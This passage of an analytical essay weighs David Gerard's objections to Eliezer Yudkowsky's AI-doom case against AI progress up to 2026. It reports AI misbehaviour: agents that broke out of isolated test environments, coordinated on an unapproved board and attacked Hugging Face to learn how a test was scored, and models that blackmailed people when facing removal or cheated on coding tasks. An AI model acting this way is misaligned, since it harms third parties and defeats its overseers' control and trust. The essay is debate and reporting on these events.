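The TIME article gives this charge some support. Yudkowsky thinks preventing extinction justifies risking nuclear war, and few goals have been used to justify a greater risk. But he stated the risk openly in a national magazine and wanted governments to decide whether to take it, whereas Bankman-Fried's scheme needed secrecy. Hostile outsiders aren't the only people who worry about such reasoning. Several of Brennan's interviewees named consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, as one of the riskiest ideas to take seriously. Brennan advises rationalists to talk about things they shouldn't do "even if you have a really good argument",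 and gives murder as an example.

### Is it theology?

Solana also sees a religion here, with a "cultish audience" around Yudkowsky, although he supports the technology industry that Gerard scorns. But while Gerard stresses Yudkowsky's sincerity and writes of true believers, Solana thinks most people who talk of doom don't believe it, because they would behave very differently if they did. He thinks they say it to look clever, which would make them less like a cult.

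In November 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize made a more testable version of the religious charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They have an obvious stake, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world. They call the book's method "more theology than science", and object that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They think it would be unfair to dismiss the book just by calling Yudkowsky and Soares religious leaders.

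Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with a list from the book's online supplement. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler, and say this is what one would expect if AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human behaviour. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

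A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay replied that some dangers won't appear until systems are very capable. An AI too weak to deceive its trainers can't show what a stronger one would do, so the theory predicts a lack of evidence now. Another commenter thought the argument about alien drives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

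The first reply is sound, but if no observation before the catastrophe can count against the theory, then observation can't do much to support it either, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty has to rest on the reasoning alone. Barnett and colleagues also overstate their case. Someone could refute the prediction by building a superintelligence with present methods and finding everybody still alive, although nobody can run that test safely if Yudkowsky is right.

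### Why a cult can be right

Even if Gerard were right about every trait, the prediction could still be true. A sect that worships a volcano may be correct that it is about to erupt, and geologists would find out by measuring the volcano rather than studying the sect.

The cult label does affect how much weight to give the believers' word. If a hundred rationalists expect doom because they read the same essays and trust the same few people, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists do "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". An outsider therefore has good reason to discount the community's consensus, but not to reject an argument they can examine directly.

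### Gerard's own part in the story

Gerard isn't a detached observer either. TracingWoodgrains, who admits to "strong opinions" and values the communities Gerard attacks, accuses him of spending years shaping the rationalists' public image through Wikipedia. According to the essay, Gerard posted more than three thousand mostly friendly comments on LessWrong in the early 2010s before turning against it. He then became the most frequent editor of Wikipedia's article about the site. TracingWoodgrains says Gerard expanded the material on the basilisk, removed favourable details and tied the site to neoreaction, an online movement against democracy.

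The most serious accusation is about Gerard's sourcing. He helped a friend, Elizabeth Sandifer, research and edit a book on neoreaction that discussed LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains says he later supported the Wikipedia passage by citing an essay about that book. Gerard had also cited a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong users identified as neoreactionaries, but later deleted the citation. In a separate dispute, Wikipedia editors voted to bar him from editing about the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander after others complained of a conflict of interest.

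When TracingWoodgrains asked for comment, Gerard replied, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time". In the earlier disputes, he had defended himself by demanding evidence from his Wikipedia edits and arguing that a critic of a fringe movement isn't in the same position as its advocates. One commenter on the essay thought it understated the links between LessWrong and neoreaction.

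By TracingWoodgrains's own chronology, others besides Gerard helped make the basilisk notorious. Slate published an article about it in July 2014, and another Wikipedia administrator added a section on it the day before Gerard began editing there. But Gerard did a great deal to keep the story in circulation, so the accounts on Wikipedia, RationalWiki and his blog aren't independent of one another.

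## Do Gerard's reasons for dismissing the danger hold up?

In June 2023, Castor and Gerard gave three reasons for ignoring warnings like Yudkowsky's, apart from their opinions of him and his followers. They argued that the technology was nowhere near dangerous, that the doom scenarios came from science fiction, and that AI companies profit from the fear.

### "Scaled-up autocomplete"

Castor and Gerard describe ChatGPT as "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". They concede that an AI takeover is "not impossible", but say present technology "is not within a million miles of that". They find Altman's expectation that bigger systems with more data would reach human-level AI ridiculous. They say more data might give "better approximations of a sequence of words", but they see no reason to believe it would make the program think like a person.

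"Autocomplete" is a fair description of how a language model produces text. In training, developers give the model a passage and have it assign a probability to each possible next word. They then adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and repeat this with text from a large part of the internet. The finished model generates text by selecting a likely next word, adding it to the passage and repeating the process.

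But you can't tell how good a program can get from the fact that it predicts words, because some words are hard to predict without working out the answer. The surest way to continue "4,817 times 309 equals" is to do the multiplication. Since 2023, developers have also gone well beyond training models to imitate text. They give models problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to a correct one. They also connect models to other software so the models can run the commands they write. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent.

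Castor and Gerard expected the technology to stall, and the sequel to their post, which Gerard summarised on his blog, included the heading "The technology is running out of steam". But AI models kept improving. By early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours, although the measurement was very noisy. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported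 in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

The proofs also weaken their claim that ChatGPT "has no idea of truth or falsity" and so hallucinates its correct answers in the same way as its wrong ones. A proof that passes the checker is correct however the model arrived at it. Their complaint still applies when nobody checks the output, as with the two lawyers they cite, who let ChatGPT write their briefs and filed precedents it had made up.

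### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, although no one had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working in its own closed-off environment. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. The attack was much like the drone story that Castor and Gerard had thought senseless, but unlike that story, it actually happened.

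Some people wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, passed on a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether it was "a very bad marketing stunt". The timeline makes that unlikely. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. The timeline comes from OpenAI's own presentation, but a company inventing a story to advertise its product would probably not choose one in which it was the last to find out.

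None of this proves that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The break-in supports one step in Yudkowsky's argument, that training can leave a system pursuing something its makers never wanted. But these agents were pursuing a test score, and people could investigate afterwards what had gone wrong, while his argument requires a system that nobody survives to study. Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considered the case for doom still open. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of "premises that aren't fully explained", and AI models getting better at mathematics doesn't explain them.

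A reader commenting under the June 2023 post made a better objection than the autocomplete one. The reader argued that if a rogue AI could kill us with an engineered germ or by launching all the missiles, the real problem is how easy those things are. That suggests protecting laboratories and launch systems whatever one thinks of AI. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that something much smarter than people would find a method nobody had thought to guard against. The events of 2026 don't settle that dispute either.

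Gerard and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that the existing systems weren't dangerous in themselves, but differed over how soon that might change. Gerard's "million miles" was a confident guess that dangerous systems were far off, and within three years it looked like a bad one. Yudkowsky had said only that he couldn't predict what the next model would be able to do, which was a safer claim.

### Robots and slave revolts

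Castor and Gerard write that every doom scenario comes "straight out of science fiction", mostly from stories where robots stand in for rebellious slaves. They trace the genre to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, a 1920 play in which manufactured workers rise up and wipe out humanity, and arguably to *Frankenstein* (1818).

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anybody built one. The TIME article also doesn't fit the description of a slave revolt well, because rebelling slaves resent their masters, whereas the AI Yudkowsky describes feels nothing about people and kills them while doing something else.

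Fiction could still mislead Yudkowsky as much as his readers. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, and a century of films and novels has made murderous machines easy to picture. His record is a better reason to doubt his judgement. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer nonetheless warns that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

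Others were still comparing AI doom to science fiction in 2026. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* takes its title from an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the telephone network comes to life. The blog treats people who fear AI and people who celebrate it as rival sects of one movement, both convinced that enormous change is coming soon. This is more useful than tracing their ideas to fiction, because we can check whether the change is coming. Both groups have predicted the speed of progress better since 2023 than the people who laughed at them.

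The argument is more convincing as an explanation of press coverage. "There's nothing like a sci-fi doomsday tale", Castor and Gerard write, and the false story about the killer drone had just spread quickly. Readers already know the plot of such tales, which makes them easier to follow than a dispute over who may license an AI model.

### Who gains from talk of doom?

Their main example of someone who profits from the fear is Sam Altman. By their account, he told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his product was a risk to the existence of the human race, then asked for rules requiring large providers such as OpenAI to get a government license before releasing their systems. Around the same time, he told the European Union that OpenAI would leave if it disliked the regulations there. Castor and Gerard think those regulations dealt with what AI companies were actually doing wrong. They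 conclude that he wanted money and a "regulatory moat", rules that would keep competitors out.

Castor and Gerard make a similar case against the Center for AI Safety's 22-word "Statement on AI Risk", which Altman promoted. The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They note that the center relies on Open Philanthropy, and that Altman largely funded Asana, the software company of Open Philanthropy's backer Dustin Moskovitz. They conclude that the statement comes from "the same small group of tech funders", and that these funders want the public to worry about science fiction instead of the damage their businesses do.

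The evidence about Altman is good, because a man who thought his product might end the world would have little reason to threaten a regulator with withdrawing it. The funding trail is much weaker, since it shows only that rich people in the technology industry invest in one another's projects. The statement itself contains no request for a licence or subsidy. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed it, and Castor and Gerard don't accuse him of any financial interest, though they mock him for later backtracking.

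Castor and Gerard also say that promoters use doom as an excuse to ignore climate change and to make money by worsening people's working conditions. The harms they cite are real. Four days after hotline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association formed a union, management replaced them with a chatbot, which then gave users damaging advice. Hollywood writers were on strike partly because studios were threatening to use AI against them. But Castor and Gerard don't show that anyone neglected these cases because they were worrying about extinction. Speakers on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 came closer to giving evidence in May 2026, when they complained about an event at which a man had mentioned data centres and labour in passing but spent most of his time on doom. That is the kind of displacement Castor and Gerard should look for, but one event is a small sample.

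The TIME article is hard to fit into this account. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down every large computing cluster, including OpenAI's, which would leave Altman with no business to protect from competitors. A shutdown would also cut the industry's use of electricity and slow the automation of people's jobs. Castor and Gerard ask sarcastically why nobody takes Altman at his word and shuts OpenAI down immediately. Yudkowsky had seriously proposed this in TIME.

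They partly avoid the difficulty by accepting that Yudkowsky is sincere. A sincere warning can still be good publicity, because anything able to destroy the world must be powerful. Transformer's *Book Review* of the 2025 book says his warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating", then immediately discusses a young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky may have helped to create the industry he wants to close. But the more sincere he is, the less we can learn from the companies' motives about whether his argument is right. Those motives explain only why an executive might repeat it.

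### The companies ask to slow down

The heads of AI companies began asking for limits much more openly in 2026. At Davos in January, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab could risk slowing down alone.

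In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and independent audits and let the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, which happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its biggest firms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had explained in July that this could happen because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder.

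Sacks and Gerard both see AI companies as acting in their own interest, but they want opposite things done about it. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, which is close to Gerard's jibe about OpenAI. But Sacks preferred to discipline the industry through product liability rather than an approval regime, whereas Gerard had accused Altman of trying to dodge European regulation.

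The suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answered, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies. A compulsory wait would certainly delay Anthropic, but it would hurt a small company with little cash more, unless the law exempted it, so much depends on which companies Congress exempts.

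The plan also differs greatly from the TIME article. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die no matter who builds it. Gerard's third reason therefore works best against executives who adopt the language of catastrophe but keep building AI, and it barely applies to Yudkowsky.

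### Has Gerard changed his mind?

Gerard was still using all three arguments in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 he titled an episode of Pivot to AI "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think". In September he wrote that the "evil scheming AI" OpenAI was fighting "doesn't exist yet". The journalist Stilgherrian wrote in a photo caption for an October 2024 interview that Gerard was ready for the AI revolution, "except it won't happen". The page for their next interview, *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (February 2026), shows him waiting for the bubble to burst.

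Gerard applied the science-fiction argument to a new case in May 2025, after Anthropic reported that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test when told it would be removed. He wrote in his headline that it did so "because Anthropic asked for a story of robot blackmail". This is a fair criticism of a test whose designers wrote most of the scenario. It is less reassuring if the model has access to a real email account, since the victim gets the message whether or not the model was acting out a story. It also can't explain the Hugging Face case, where the agents had no such script.

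Gerard's third argument is now mainly about money. Mendelson introduced him on the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy as someone who would explain that the AI bubble, like cryptocurrency, is a scam funded by venture capitalists. Gerard has also covered the industry's power and water use. In August 2025 he expected the bubble to last until 2027. He may be right about the finances, but investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as many did on Britain's railways in the 1840s. In 2023, when a reader who used AI at work objected to the comparison with blockchain, Gerard himself replied that "there's interesting stuff that works", and that he would prefer people not to call it AI.

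Gerard was no gentler with executives who warned of catastrophe. In April 2026 he called Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman an "AI doomsday crank". He has no known response to the break-in at Hugging Face three months later, the proof of the local smoothing conjecture six months later, or Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
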